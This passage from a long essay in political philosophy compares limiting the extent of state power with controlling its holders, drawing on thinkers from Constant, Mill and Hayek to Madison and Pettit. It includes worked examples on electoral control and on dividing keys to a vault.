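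Spencer's test gives a reason for majority rule and also limits it, but the limit changes with public opinion. If nearly everyone came to want public libraries, which Spencer opposed, his test would seem to allow them. He also measures liberty by how few restraints a government imposes, so he objects to workshop inspectors as well as to the Sunday beer law. Mill disagreed about the workshops. He thought the state may in principle make employers protect their workers, because trade affects other people.

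The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that what keeps power from being arbitrary is "not the source but the limitation of power". He was answering the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who had argued that if a parliament can keep a few state controls in check, it can keep many in check. Hayek argued that a parliament loses control when the state's powers are wide, because a majority can often agree on a general rule but not on how many pigs farmers should rear, which coal mines should operate or what boots should cost. A parliament that decides to plan such things must hand them to experts, who choose between the needs of different people. It can then accept or reject their plan as a whole, but it has no agreed alternative, so in the end it only chooses who will have almost absolute power.

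This is a better argument against relying on elections than the claim that majorities may be wicked, because it applies even to a parliament of well-meaning people. Hayek's evidence for it is weaker. He says that Germany already had to be governed dictatorially before 1933, but Germany had also suffered a depression and a lost war. Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways soon after his book appeared, and the voters still removed the government in 1951. Hayek could reply that he had in mind a fully planned economy, which Britain never had.

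In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained why people easily confuse how far power extends with who holds it. People who ask how far others may interfere with them are asking about what Berlin calls negative liberty, while those who ask who governs them usually want a share in governing, or to be their own masters, which he connects with positive liberty. Both wishes are reasonable, but satisfying one does not satisfy the other. A democracy may interfere a great deal with its citizens, and an easygoing despot may leave them alone. Berlin accepted that self-government might on the whole protect civil liberties better than other systems, but he denied that it had to.

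Berlin credits Constant with seeing that the main problem is how much authority anyone should have, whoever holds it. Berlin's own account sets limits that no government may cross, such as the rule against punishing people without trial, and he bases them on norms that people have accepted widely and for a long time. But Constant ended his 1819 lecture on ancient and modern liberty by warning people not to give up their share in political power, which he thought they needed to protect their private freedom.

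### Compulsory schooling under three tests

All these writers agree that electing a government does not settle how far its power may extend, but they limit that power differently. Constant and Berlin name things that no government may do. Mill would allow interference only with conduct that harms others. Hayek wants the government to bind itself by general rules, announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan their lives. He compares these rules to a highway code, which regulates traffic without telling anyone where to drive.

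Suppose a parliament requires every child between six and fourteen to attend a state school and learn a single official curriculum. A judge applying Constant's 1815 list of rights would look for one the law violates. The list includes religious liberty, so the school may not impose a creed. It does not mention a parent's choice of school, so the judge would have to decide whether "individual liberty" covers it.

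Mill supported compulsory education but opposed compulsory state schools. He argued that a father who leaves his child untaught wrongs both the child and society, so the state may examine every child once a year and fine the father of one who cannot read. It may also pay school fees for the poor. But parents should choose the school, because Mill thought a general state education would serve only for "moulding people to be exactly like one another". To keep the government from steering opinion, he would limit the examinations to facts and science. Questions on religion and politics would cover only who holds an opinion and on what grounds.

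Less of this law would fail Hayek's requirement of general rules, whatever he thought about schools, because the law applies to every family and parents know years ahead what the state will demand. Mill's scheme fits that requirement less well in one detail, since the father is spared if he has "some sufficient ground of excuse" and an official would have to judge each excuse on its merits. Spencer would reject both schemes, because he counts laws that made parents send their children to school among the coercive measures of his time. He and Mill both let the state restrain one person to protect another, but Mill thinks a parent can injure a child by doing nothing.

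Each test has a gap. A list omits whatever its drafters did not foresee. General rules can still be harsh, since a law confining everyone to their homes after dark is general and predictable. People can dispute what counts as harm under Mill's principle, but it handles schooling best because it distinguishes making a parent educate his child from deciding what the child will believe. It would protect the baker badly without a rule about trials.

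### Who decides where the limit lies

Whichever test a country adopts, somebody has to apply it. If voters and their representatives apply it, a majority judges its own case, but if judges apply it, a few unelected people can overrule everyone else. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed the objection to letting judges decide in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) and *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He imagines a society with working elections and courts, in which most people take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Parents who disagree about the school law differ over what a child is owed, not over whether to prefer liberty to tyranny. Judges will disagree about it too, and they will settle the matter by voting. Waldron asks why a majority of nine judges should prevail over a majority of the people's representatives, when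 elections at least give every citizen an equal say.

A written constitution does not remove the difficulty. A list of rights written by an earlier majority binds people who never voted for it, and Spencer had conceded that an old agreement cannot bind posterity. Waldron accepts that people have rights against the majority but denies that courts should have the last word on them. So a country could follow him and still believe in limits, but its legislature would decide whether it had itself overstepped them.

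The main reply is that majority rule depends on certain rights. A vote means little if the government can close newspapers, ban the opposition or arrest its candidates. The American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges may therefore protect the political process, and minorities shut out of it by prejudice, without replacing the voters' values with their own. Waldron answers that people disagree about the rules of democracy too, such as how to draw electoral districts or pay for campaigns. He also accepts that his argument applies only where elections work and most people care about rights, which leaves out many of the countries where limits matter most.

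Ely's reply covers only part of what Constant and Mill wanted to protect. It gives convinced democrats a reason to forbid jailing people without trial, because a government can use that power on people who vote or campaign against it. But it gives them no comparable reason to let people in Wales buy beer on Sundays.

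## The case for controlling the holders instead

The writers who preferred to control the people in power agreed that power can do harm, but they thought a government too weak to oppress anyone would also be too weak to protect anyone. They cared about how rulers get their power, whom they must answer to, and how they can lose it.

### Why structure might matter more than extent

Alexander Hamilton gave the clearest statement of this view in *The Federalist 31* (1788). It was one of the newspaper essays that he, John Jay and James Madison published under the shared pen name Publius to urge New York to ratify the American constitution. Opponents complained that the new federal government could tax without limit. Hamilton replied that a government should have every power it needs for the tasks people give it, with no other control than a regard for the public good and "the sense of the people".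 He thought it almost as certain as geometry that a power should match its purpose. Since nobody can say in advance how large a danger a nation will face, he argued against any limit on the means of meeting it.

His opponents also feared that Congress would slowly take over every source of revenue and leave the state governments with none. Hamilton distinguished two versions of this complaint. Some critics meant that the powers in the constitution would have this effect if officials used them as intended, and he agreed to debate that. Others meant that federal officials would usurp powers the constitution had not given them. He thought this second argument could be made against any constitution, whatever its limits, because a nervous reader can always imagine a usurper. He concluded that people who fear usurpation should look to how a government is built, "not to the nature or extent of its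 powers".

One more legal limit will not stop an official who is willing to take powers the law denies him. If the town's official already forges warrants, repealing his right to jail people without trial changes little by itself, and the townspeople need somebody who can catch and dismiss him. But this argument works only against limits on the scope of his powers. Limiting the number of his constables would still help, since an official with forty can seize new powers more easily than an official with four.

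Hamilton used the states as his evidence. Their governments had complete sovereignty, he wrote, yet people felt safe because of how they had formed those governments and because officials depended on the voters. He argued that if the federal government offered the same security, people should stop worrying about it. He did not mention that Virginia, Massachusetts and several other states had also adopted declarations of rights, listing things their governments must not do. The federal constitution gained its own list in 1791. Hamilton also gave some weight to the extent of power. He ends the essay by advising readers to put aside guesses about usurpation, study the powers "as they are delineated in the constitution", and leave the people to keep the balance between the federal government and the states.

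Hamilton was also suspicious of people who warn against strong government. In the opening essay of the series, he claims that dangerous ambition hides more often behind zeal for the people's rights than behind zeal for firm government, and that most of the men who destroyed republics began by flattering the people. He names no examples in the essay. Constant later had the opposite suspicion, about politicians who leave a great power alone because they expect to inherit it. Neither man's suspicion shows how much power a government needs.

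Twelve years before Hamilton wrote, Jeremy Bentham had gone further in *A Fragment on Government* (1776), denying that rulers have less power in a free country than in a despotic one. The book attacks William Blackstone, the leading writer on English law, who had written that every state must contain an absolute and uncontrolled authority. Bentham ridicules Blackstone's reasoning but accepts most of his conclusion. He holds that the limits on supreme authority are no more certain in a free state than in a despotic one, at least when that authority rests on custom.

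Bentham argues that a country is free because of how it distributes authority among different ranks of people and how its rulers get their right to rule. In a free country, rulers and subjects change places often and easily, so their interests blend. A subject has a right to hear the reasons for every act of power against him and to have them publicly discussed. Anyone may complain in the press. Discontented people may meet, make plans and oppose the government in every way short of revolt.

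Regular exchange of places between rulers and subjects answers part of Constant's objection to Rousseau, because Bentham needs only rulers who expect to be subjects again soon. Bentham's freedoms of the press and of association are harder to fit into his theory, because they limit the extent of a government's power by forbidding it to close newspapers or break up meetings. He could reply that these freedoms bind only the executive, which the legislature controls, but then the legislature could stop the people from watching it.

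Bentham had two reasons for not limiting the legislature itself. First, nobody had defined the limits clearly enough for people to know beforehand which laws would cross them. He thought critics who called a law void either offered no rule at all or meant that the law did more harm than good, in which case they should say so and argue about the harm. Second, limits would let judges control the legislature. If a tax law is void, a collector who takes the money by force is a trespasser, and a judge has to decide whether to punish him. In Bentham's England, this would have moved power from a Parliament that the people had some share in choosing to judges whom the king alone appointed, though Bentham admitted that a power to annul laws is far smaller than a power to make them. Waldron's case against judicial review is similar, but it doesn't depend on a king appointing the judges.

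Bentham also makes an exception that helps Constant a good deal. He writes that a supreme authority can have limits if an "express convention" sets them, and he cites the German Empire, the Dutch provinces and the Swiss cantons. In his view, political power consists only of people's habit of obeying and their readiness to continue, and they may be ready to obey some orders and not others. If an agreement names a kind of law that the rulers may not pass, everybody can see when the rulers pass one, and they all learn at the same moment that they may stop obeying. Bentham left open whether such limits make people happier. But a ban on jailing anyone without trial names an act that a whole town can recognise, unlike a ban on unjust laws.

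### Why a check needs power of its own

Bentham's friend and follower James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, tried to prove that it is never safe to weaken the people who check a government. In his essay *Government* (1820), written for a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, he begins by assuming that anyone strong enough will take what he wants from those who are weaker. People need a government for that reason, but the people in it have the same nature, so every reason for setting up a government is also a reason for guarding against it.

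James Mill argues that a whole community would not harm itself on purpose, but it cannot govern. A crowd cannot deliberate calmly, and people who spent their days in assemblies would have no time to work. So a few must govern, and they will rob the rest unless something prevents them. Mill denies that a king or a nobility would take what they want and then leave everyone in peace, because they want obedience as well as goods, and nobody ever feels he has enough obedience. To get it, they will use favours funded by plunder, and terror, which works better. His example is the English gentleman, whom he takes as a favourable specimen of civilised humanity. In the West Indies, with few checks on them, such gentlemen had enslaved people and treated them with a cruelty that horrified their countrymen at home.

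James Mill also saw no safety in balancing a king, a nobility and a popular assembly against one another, since any two of them would gain by combining to take the third's power. He put his hope in a body of representatives, chosen by the community to check the government. He argued that this body must be strong enough to overcome everyone with an interest in abusing power, including the king and the nobles together if they might join forces. Giving it less power would make it useless.

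But representatives have the same nature as kings and will abuse such great power if they can. Reducing that power would be unsafe, so James Mill concludes that only their time in office can be limited. A man who makes laws for one year and lives under them for the next twenty would lose more from bad laws as a subject than he could gain from them as a legislator. Voters may re-elect a good representative as often as they like, and Mill thinks they should, because he learns the work. Mill puts little trust in punishing bad representatives, because abuses of power are often hard to define and harder to prove, whereas voters can remove a man because they suspect him.

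The weak step in this argument is the claim that the amount of power cannot shrink. James Mill says that a check needs as much power as will overcome what it has to check, "and no more", so parliament needs much less power to stop a king with five thousand soldiers than one with fifty thousand. James Mill takes the executive's power as given, whereas Constant would reduce it first, after which a smaller check would do. A check can also be just a power to refuse. A parliament that can only stop the army's pay cannot use the army to rob anyone. Bentham had distinguished refusing from acting when he wrote about judges, but James Mill's representatives can do more than refuse, because they make the laws as well as watch over the executive.

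He did establish the narrower point that as long as a country keeps a powerful executive, it cannot make itself safer by weakening only the people who oversee that executive.

### Whose interests the voters share

Short terms make representatives obey the voters, but this protects everybody only if the voters have no reason to rob those without a vote. James Mill tries to calculate what share of the population must vote to remove that reason. If voters outnumber non-voters by two to one, each voter gains only half of what he would get from oppressing one person, and Mill thinks good government would be worth more to him. As the proportion of voters falls, each one gains more from oppression. Once voters are a minority, each has more than one person to oppress, and Mill concludes that bad government is certain.

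He then removes more than half the population from the electorate. People whose interests are included in those of others may lose the vote "without inconvenience", he writes. He applies this to children, and to women because the interest of almost all women is "involved either in that of their fathers or in that of their husbands". He would even accept a voting age of forty for men, since most older men have sons and care what happens to them.

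This damages the whole argument, which depends on the premise that nobody is safe with a person who has unchecked power over them. James Mill trusts a husband to care for his wife but not a king to care for his subjects, even though English law at the time gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. If affection and a shared household are enough to restrain a husband, a royalist may ask why similar feelings could not restrain a king, and if they are not enough, women need votes. Mill's own arithmetic also weakens his case for excluding women. Men were about half of the adult population, so if only men voted, each would have about one woman to oppress, and by his reasoning good government can be expected only when that ratio is lower.

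William Thompson and Anna Wheeler answered James Mill on behalf of women in an 1825 book. John Stuart Mill later recalled that he and his friends had rejected his father's view, and that Bentham had sided with them. The best-known reply came from the historian and Whig politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, who reviewed the essay in March 1829. He wrote that one might as well declare that a king's interest is involved in that of his people. He pointed out that men in most of the world had treated women as servants or slaves, and that even in the countries that treated them best, the laws were generally unfavourable to them. Macaulay wanted to show that James Mill had dropped his own premise as soon as it led to a conclusion he disliked; he was not campaigning for women's votes.

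Macaulay's larger complaint, in the review reprinted in his *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*, was that James Mill had deduced a science of politics from a few assumptions about human nature and ignored how actual governments behaved. Mill admitted that the Danes lived under an absolute king and were as well governed as anyone in Europe. Since other despots had been monsters, he decided that history was inconclusive and that he must reason from human nature instead. To Macaulay this meant believing a theory because a fact contradicted it. Macaulay asked whether any of the hundreds of absolute princes who had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries had really left his subjects nothing beyond bare subsistence.

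Macaulay explained their restraint by arguing that bodily pleasures cost little, and that beyond them most people want the good opinion of others and find public hatred intolerable. James Mill had said much the same in an essay on jurisprudence, which suggested that the fear of disapproval might almost replace other means of preventing crime. Macaulay found it odd that Mill forgot this fear when he wrote about kings.

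The objection refutes the claim that every unchecked ruler will plunder as much as he can. It also weighs against Constant's claim that excessive power is an evil in anyone's hands. But a ruler cares most about the opinion of people he regards as his equals. The West Indian slave owner lived among other slave owners, and their good opinion did not protect the people he owned. According to James Mill, the attention of the English public checked the masters for some years before emancipation. Concern for reputation therefore protects people poorly when the powerful do not care what they think.

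### Dismissing a government without violence

Macaulay also found a gap in the plan for short terms. By James Mill's own reasoning, representatives become a small group with an interest of their own as soon as they take their seats. Macaulay asked why they should not vote themselves a term of ten years, or declare themselves senators for life. A British parliament had done something similar in 1716, when it passed the Septennial Act and extended its own maximum term from three years to seven. Its members did not face the voters again until 1722. They had the legal power to do this, and James Mill had said that nobody could reduce power of that sort.

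The philosopher Karl Popper centred his theory of democracy on removing bad rulers. He set it out in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and restated it for *The Economist* in *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988). In his account, philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule, and had answered the best people, the whole people, or the workers. Popper thought the question misleading because it draws attention away from what happens if the chosen rulers turn out badly. The English revolutionaries of 1649 proclaimed the people's divine right to rule, which immediately served to establish Oliver Cromwell's dictatorship. Popper asked instead how to build a state so that bad rulers can be removed "without bloodshed, without violence". His answer was to let a majority vote dismiss the government.

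Popper expects less of voters than most theorists of democracy do. He does not claim that the majority will be right, or even usually right. He denies that the people rule at all, since governments do that. But he thinks people who have felt the effects of a government's policies are at least partly qualified to judge it, even if they could never have designed those policies. He can choose democracy without being certain that it is good, because he is certain that dictatorship is evil. Even a benevolent dictator, in his view, would do wrong by taking away everyone else's responsibility.

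Popper judged electoral systems by how clearly they let voters dismiss those in power. He opposed proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, because it tends to produce coalitions in which no party is clearly to blame. A leader most voters have turned against can stay in office by recruiting a small party. Popper preferred a system with two large parties, in which a defeated party is clearly out of power and has to rethink its position. Coalitions can make leaders harder to remove, but voters can also remove a whole coalition, as Germans did under proportional representation in 1998.

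Popper belongs only partly to the camp that relies on controlling rulers, because he also limits the extent of the voters' own power. Those who define democracy as the rule of the people struggle to explain what should happen if the people vote for a dictatorship. Popper answers that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets voters dismiss their government. In a passage from *In Search of a Better World*, quoted in the blog post *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'*, he says the fundamental question is how much power a government should have. He then restates it more precisely as how to stop incompetent and dishonest rulers from doing too much harm.

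### A model of electoral control

Economists later worked out how the threat of dismissal could restrain a selfish ruler. Robert Barro, in *The Control of Politicians* (1973), and John Ferejohn, in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), treated re-election as a reward that voters can withhold. The following example is simpler than either of their models, and its numbers are illustrative.

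In each term, a ruler can either seize everything within his reach, which is worth R to him, or take a smaller amount r that the voters tolerate, such as a good salary and a few posts for his friends. The voters keep him in office if he takes r, but if he seizes R they dismiss him and he gets nothing more. He values a gain next term at only d times the same gain now, where d is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor.

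A ruler who behaves in every term gets r + dr + d²r and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − d). A ruler who seizes gets R once. He therefore behaves if r/(1 − d) is at least R, or in other words if

r ≥ (1 − d)R.

With d = 0.8 and R = 100, r must be at least 20, so the voters prevent a theft of 100 by letting him have 20 each term. This works even if he is dishonest, and it does not reduce his power. The voters also do not need to know who will come after him, because the same threat restrains any successor who values office as much. This is a serious reply to Constant, who thought a great power dangerous partly because nobody can know who will inherit it.

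The result depends on how much the ruler values the future. If he is ill, or expects to lose the next election whatever he does, d might be only 0.3, and he will seize unless the voters let him have 70. If the law forbids him to stand again, he has no later term to lose. Limiting the town's official to a single one-year term therefore shortens the time in which he can do harm but removes his reason to behave. James Mill's short terms kept that reason because voters could renew them.

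So far a seizure has always cost the ruler his office. In practice he may be able to hide it, or miscount the votes, or arrest the person standing against him. Let q be the probability that he stays in office after seizing. He then gets R now and may have the chance to do it again, so seizing in every term is worth R + dqR + d²q²R and so on, or R/(1 − dq). To make him behave, the voters must now allow him

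r ≥ R(1 − d)/(1 − dq).

| Chance of staying in office after a seizure (q) | Least the voters must allow him each term (r), if d = 0.8 and R = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 |

When q reaches 1, the voters would have to let him take everything he could seize in every term, so the election no longer restrains him. The amount he can demand rises slowly at first. It increases by 13 as his chance of survival goes from zero to one half, and by another 67 as it goes from one half to certainty. Voters may therefore lose much of their hold over a ruler before his behaviour gets noticeably worse.

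Accountability weakens when a ruler has power over his own removal. If the town's official can jail people without trial, he can jail the candidate who hopes to replace him, so this power increases q as well as R. A power to set the price of bread might be worth as much to him in bribes, but it would do less to keep him in office. Someone who relies entirely on elections therefore has the same reason as Ely to deny every government the powers that would protect it from the voters.

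Reducing R also helps in this model, because r falls in proportion to it. If q is 0.5 and a reform halves R to 50, the voters need to allow the ruler only 17 instead of 33. If the powers he loses are also the ones that protected him from dismissal, q falls to 0 and the voters need to allow him only 10. This favours Constant, but R measures only what a ruler can take for himself, and the powers that let him take it may also let him do things the voters need.

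The model treats the voters as one person who notices and resents every theft. Ferejohn saw that a ruler can play divided voters off against one another. The ruler can rob a minority and share the proceeds with the majority, who then do not want to dismiss him. Voters can prevent this if they agree to judge him by how the whole country has fared.

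## Dividing power and making it answerable

Elections do little to protect a minority from being robbed when the majority shares the proceeds. An older remedy is to arrange a government so that no single body can carry out the robbery. Since the 1990s, republican philosophers have revived another, giving everybody who lives under a power some control over how its holders use it. Supporters of both remedies think a government can have ample power and ordinary officials, as long as other people can stop those officials or hold them to account. They therefore reject the idea that we must choose between shrinking a power and finding better people to hold it.

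### Montesquieu and the power to refuse

The French magistrate Montesquieu made the classic case for dividing power in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He thought experience showed that everyone with power tends to abuse it and pushes it as far as it will go, so even virtue needs limits. To prevent the abuse, he wrote, "power should be a check to power".

Montesquieu distinguished the power to make laws, the power to carry out public decisions such as war and peace, and the power to judge crimes and disputes. If the same people make the laws and carry them out, they may pass tyrannical laws in order to apply them tyrannically. If a legislator is also a judge, he can change the law to suit the case in front of him. The town official from the first section would be far more dangerous if he could write the law against the baker, arrest him under it and then try him.

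Montesquieu knew that several officials are not always safer than one. Venice had separate bodies for making laws, executing them and judging, but nobles from the same ruling class filled all of them, so he thought they made up almost a single power. Rome once suspended its magistrates and let ten men, the decemvirs, draw up a code of laws. Together they held all three powers and became tyrants. The Molossi, an ancient people of Epirus, tried to limit royal power by having two kings, but this weakened the state more than it weakened royal power.

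Montesquieu admired a constitution, which he took to be England's, in which the holders of power can block one another. He distinguishes the power of "resolving", or giving orders, from the power of "rejecting" what others have decided. The king may reject a law but may not write one. The nobles may reject a tax but may not propose or amend it, because they might be tempted to profit from it. Someone who can only refuse cannot rob or jail anybody by himself, so a constitution can give several people that power at little risk. Montesquieu admits that this arrangement would tend to produce inaction, but he expects events to force the powers to act together. He also denies the legislature any right to halt the executive, whose work is often urgent.

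He also limited what the executive may do. He wrote that liberty ends if the executive can imprison people who can give security for their good behaviour, unless they face a capital charge that the courts will hear at once. But if the legislature feared a conspiracy, he allowed it to authorise the executive to jail suspects for a short time. The executive could therefore jail the baker with the legislature's approval in some cases where it could not do so alone.

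### Madison's rival officials

Critics of the American constitution of 1787 complained that it mixed Montesquieu's three powers. James Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), accepted the principle behind the complaint. He called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person, a few or many hold them, and even if the holders are elected. He treated the total "mass of power" and its distribution as separate subjects, and discussed only the distribution here.

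Madison argued that the critics had misread Montesquieu. The English king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords tried impeachments, so Montesquieu cannot have objected to every mixture of powers. He objected to the same people holding the whole of two powers. Madison also found that no state constitution kept the powers completely apart. Maryland's, for example, declared that they should remain separate for ever but let the legislature choose the governor. In *The Federalist 48* (1788) he argued that some mixing is necessary, because written boundaries, or "parchment barriers", will not hold unless each branch has some control over the others.

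An official who has a veto may not use it. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison therefore proposed giving the members of each department both the means to resist the others and personal motives for doing so. A president who lets the legislature take over his powers becomes less important, so his ambition leads him to defend his office. This works only if he does not owe his post or his salary to the people he has to resist. Madison admitted that the need for such devices reflects badly on human nature, but said that people need government, and controls on it, only because they are not angels. He still regarded the government's dependence on the people as the main control, and these rivalries as "auxiliary precautions".

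Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest department in a republic, so he would split it into two chambers, with different methods of election and as little connection between them as possible. He thought the executive was weaker and needed strengthening, but he hesitated to give it an absolute veto because a timid president might not use it on ordinary occasions and a treacherous one might abuse it in a crisis.

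### When the divided powers agree

James Mill expected any two powers in a mixed government to join against the third. Constant's objection holds even if none of the powers loses. If the total amount of power is unlimited, he writes, the separate powers "have only to form a coalition", and nothing can then protect anyone from them. A rule that an official must ask the legislature before jailing a citizen gives the citizen little protection, because the legislature may say yes, so Constant wanted to forbid the act to every authority.

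Dividing power among branches of government may not protect people when the branches act together, as they did in the United States during the Second World War. In February 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from the West Coast. In March, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, and in December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal. The government held about 120,000 people of Japanese descent in camps without trial, most of them American citizens. No branch had to usurp the powers of another. The constitution also forbade the government to take anyone's liberty without due process of law, but that limit did not protect them either.

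Madison thought divided powers would seldom combine, because too many different people would have to agree. *The Federalist 62* (1788), which scholars usually attribute to him, says that a second chamber doubles the people's security, because any plot against them then needs "the concurrence of two distinct bodies". Under the original constitution, voters chose the House of Representatives every two years, state legislatures chose senators for six years, special electors chose a president for four, and judges served for life. Angry voters might take over the House quickly, but they would need years to change who held the other offices.

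Madison also replied that the Americans had divided power between the states and the federal government before dividing it again within each, so one level of government could resist the other. He added that a large country contains so many interests and religious sects that a majority can seldom unite to oppress anyone. He thought that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its factions would soon do so much harm that they themselves would call for a ruler independent of them all. But he considered such a ruler a poor safeguard, because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against everybody. Constant's hereditary monarch was a ruler of this kind.

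Political parties soon weakened Madison's design, because they gave people in different offices a common interest. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American officials compete mainly as members of parties, and that the branches check one another much less when one party controls them. This had already happened by 1798, when the Federalists held the presidency and both chambers of Congress and made false and malicious writing against the government a crime. Federal courts jailed several of the party's critics, including a congressman. Madison drafted a protest for Virginia and Thomas Jefferson one for Kentucky, but no other state joined them. Voters removed the Federalists in 1800, and the law expired the following March, as scheduled.

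Madison's arrangement therefore works best for people who have allies somewhere in the system. Jefferson's supporters held seats in Congress and governed states, and they won the next election. The Japanese Americans of 1942 were a small minority whom much of the country feared, and the law barred those born in Japan from becoming citizens or voting. The variety of interests and sects that Madison relied on did not protect them, because neighbours who differed on nearly everything else could still unite against them.

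Constant also accepted the division of power. He wanted institutions that gave each official an obvious and lasting interest in staying within his own powers, an aim very close to Madison's. But he would settle the limits of power first, and this order makes sense because rivalry between officials protects only the people whom at least one official wants to defend.

### Whether splitting power makes it smaller

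If Constant is right that divided powers can recombine, dividing a power does not reduce its total. Hayek claimed the opposite in *The Road to Serfdom*: "To split or decentralise power is necessarily to reduce the absolute amount of power." He was replying to socialists who argued that a central planning board would have no more power than private boards of directors collectively had. Hayek thought this a play on words. He counted only power that some person can consciously use over others, and nobody can use the private boards' combined power unless they act together.

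Hayek and Constant disagree partly about what to measure. When two officials must sign every warrant, Hayek measures what either can do alone, while Constant measures what both could do if they agreed.

Even by Hayek's measure, the result depends on how one splits the power. Suppose a town keeps its money in a vault with one lock, and the treasurer has the only key. The council could add a second lock and give its key to someone else, so that both people must be present to open the vault. Or it could keep the single lock and give a second person a copy of the key. Assume that each keyholder has a one-in-ten chance of being a thief and a one-in-ten chance of being missing or stubborn when the town urgently needs money, and that all these chances are independent.

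| Arrangement | Chance that somebody can steal the money | Chance that the town cannot open the vault in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One lock, one key | 10% | 10% |
| Two locks, with a different key for each | 1% | 19% |
| One lock, two copies of the key | 19% | 1% |

With two locks, a theft needs two thieves, and the chance that both keyholders are thieves is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With two copies of one key, a single thief is enough, and the chance that at least one of the two holders is a thief is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Both councils could say they had divided the treasurer's power, but only the second lock makes theft less likely. It also means the town more often fails to get at its own money. The two kings of the Molossi were closer to two people holding copies of the same key.

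The second lock also protects the money less if the keyholders resemble each other. Suppose there is an even chance that the council picks two members of one family, who are either both thieves or both honest. The chance of two thieves is then half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%, more than five times the figure in the table. If the council always chose from that family, the second lock would not reduce the chance of theft at all. Montesquieu made this complaint about Venice, and a party that controls several branches of government has much the same effect.

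Hayek mostly discusses jobs and goods, where harming someone takes many people's cooperation. A mill owner who refuses to employ a man cannot make him destitute while other employers are willing to hire him, so splitting one employer into ten protects the worker. But if one careless factory can release enough waste to kill all the fish in a river, ten factories with ten owners are more likely to do it than one. Splitting ownership would still help if each of the ten were small enough to damage only a short stretch of water. Hayek's "necessarily" is true only if the harm needs several holders to agree, or if each share is too small to do the whole damage.

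### Power that its holder never uses

In the vault example, the test of an arrangement is how likely somebody is to do harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this test leaves out part of what is wrong with living under another person's power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived the idea, which he traced to Rome, that a free person is one who has no master. On this view, a slave is unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he likes.

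Pettit calls this condition domination, being subject to a power of interference that one does not control. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he illustrates it with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife and lets her do almost anything, but the law and custom of the time allow him to stop her. Pettit says that Nora is unfree because she needs her husband's goodwill even for the choices he never interferes with. James Mill had argued that women did not need the vote because their husbands would look after their interests. On Pettit's theory, that would not have been enough even if every husband had done so, because wives would still have depended on their husbands' goodwill.

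The same reasoning fills a gap in Constant's argument about security, which is weak when somebody can guarantee that an official will be gentle. On Pettit's view, even a gentle official dominates the baker if the baker cannot stop him.

Pettit also holds that a power can interfere with people without dominating them. He imagines giving a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, with instructions to hand it back only at a day's notice. If he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she frustrates his wish but follows an arrangement he controls. Pettit thinks a state can likewise tax people and jail burglars without dominating them, if the citizens control how it does so. He therefore objects to power that citizens don't control, even when its holder is good, but not to large power as such.

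To give citizens that control, he recommends a mixed constitution, in which separate bodies share power and none has the final word. Unlike Hobbes and Rousseau, he sees no need for one supreme authority. He also wants citizens to have the right to contest decisions in court, before an ombudsman, in the press and through street protest. He compares voters to a law's authors and people who challenge it to its editors. If the town's official jails the baker, the baker can demand a reason and challenge the decision in a court the official does not control, without first winning over a majority.

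### Whether the chance of interference is enough

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), argue that unused power makes people less free only by making interference more probable. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subdue a nearby village but has no wish to do so and lives alone in the hills. Kramer argues that if there is no chance the giant will interfere, the villagers are as free as they would be without him.

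Pettit replied that this view implies that people can free themselves by flattery. Suppose the official jails one critic in ten but never jails anyone who praises him. The baker can then reduce his risk to zero by praising the official every morning. It would be strange to say that he has become free when he has only learned to ingratiate himself.

Carter and Kramer have a good answer, because they consider which combinations of actions are open to a person rather than counting his options one at a time. The flattering baker can still bake and walk about the town, but he cannot do so while keeping quiet about the official's virtues or criticising him. He has therefore lost many combinations by flattering the official. This also explains most of what is wrong with Torvald's power, since Nora has to charm him to get what she wants.

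Pettit and Kramer would still disagree about the giant, since the villagers need not flatter him. Pettit would say that they depend on his will, and Kramer that this dependence doesn't reduce their freedom. Their disagreement matters less in politics than in philosophy, because no town can know that its official and all his successors have no wish to use their power. Someone who cares only about how likely interference is therefore also has good reason to want courts and vetoes. The two sides would still disagree about how much a town should spend to control a power that its holder is very unlikely to abuse.

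### The protector who could dominate

Thomas Simpson made a different objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). To stop the official from dominating the baker, somebody must be strong enough to overcome the official. In a republic this is ultimately the people, who can resist a government that exceeds its powers. But a people strong enough to do that could also jail the baker, and he could not stop them. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, because any protector who can prevent domination can also dominate.

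Pettit and Frank Lovett replied in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2018) that a crowd of strangers who might one day join together does not yet have a common will or a way of acting on it. Republicans can also rely on shared norms. If everyone in the town expects the others to condemn an attack on the baker, each has a reason not to start one, and anyone who tries to organise one will meet resistance.

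These points make domination by the people less likely but not impossible. The townspeople could organise, and they could stop believing in the norm, as many Americans did when it came to their Japanese neighbours in 1942. If Pettit says that they probably won't, he is measuring freedom by probability, as Carter and Kramer do. He could say instead that a norm is a real obstacle even if people might one day abandon it, just as a wall is an obstacle even if people might pull it down. That is reasonable, but it means republican freedom comes in degrees and is never complete.

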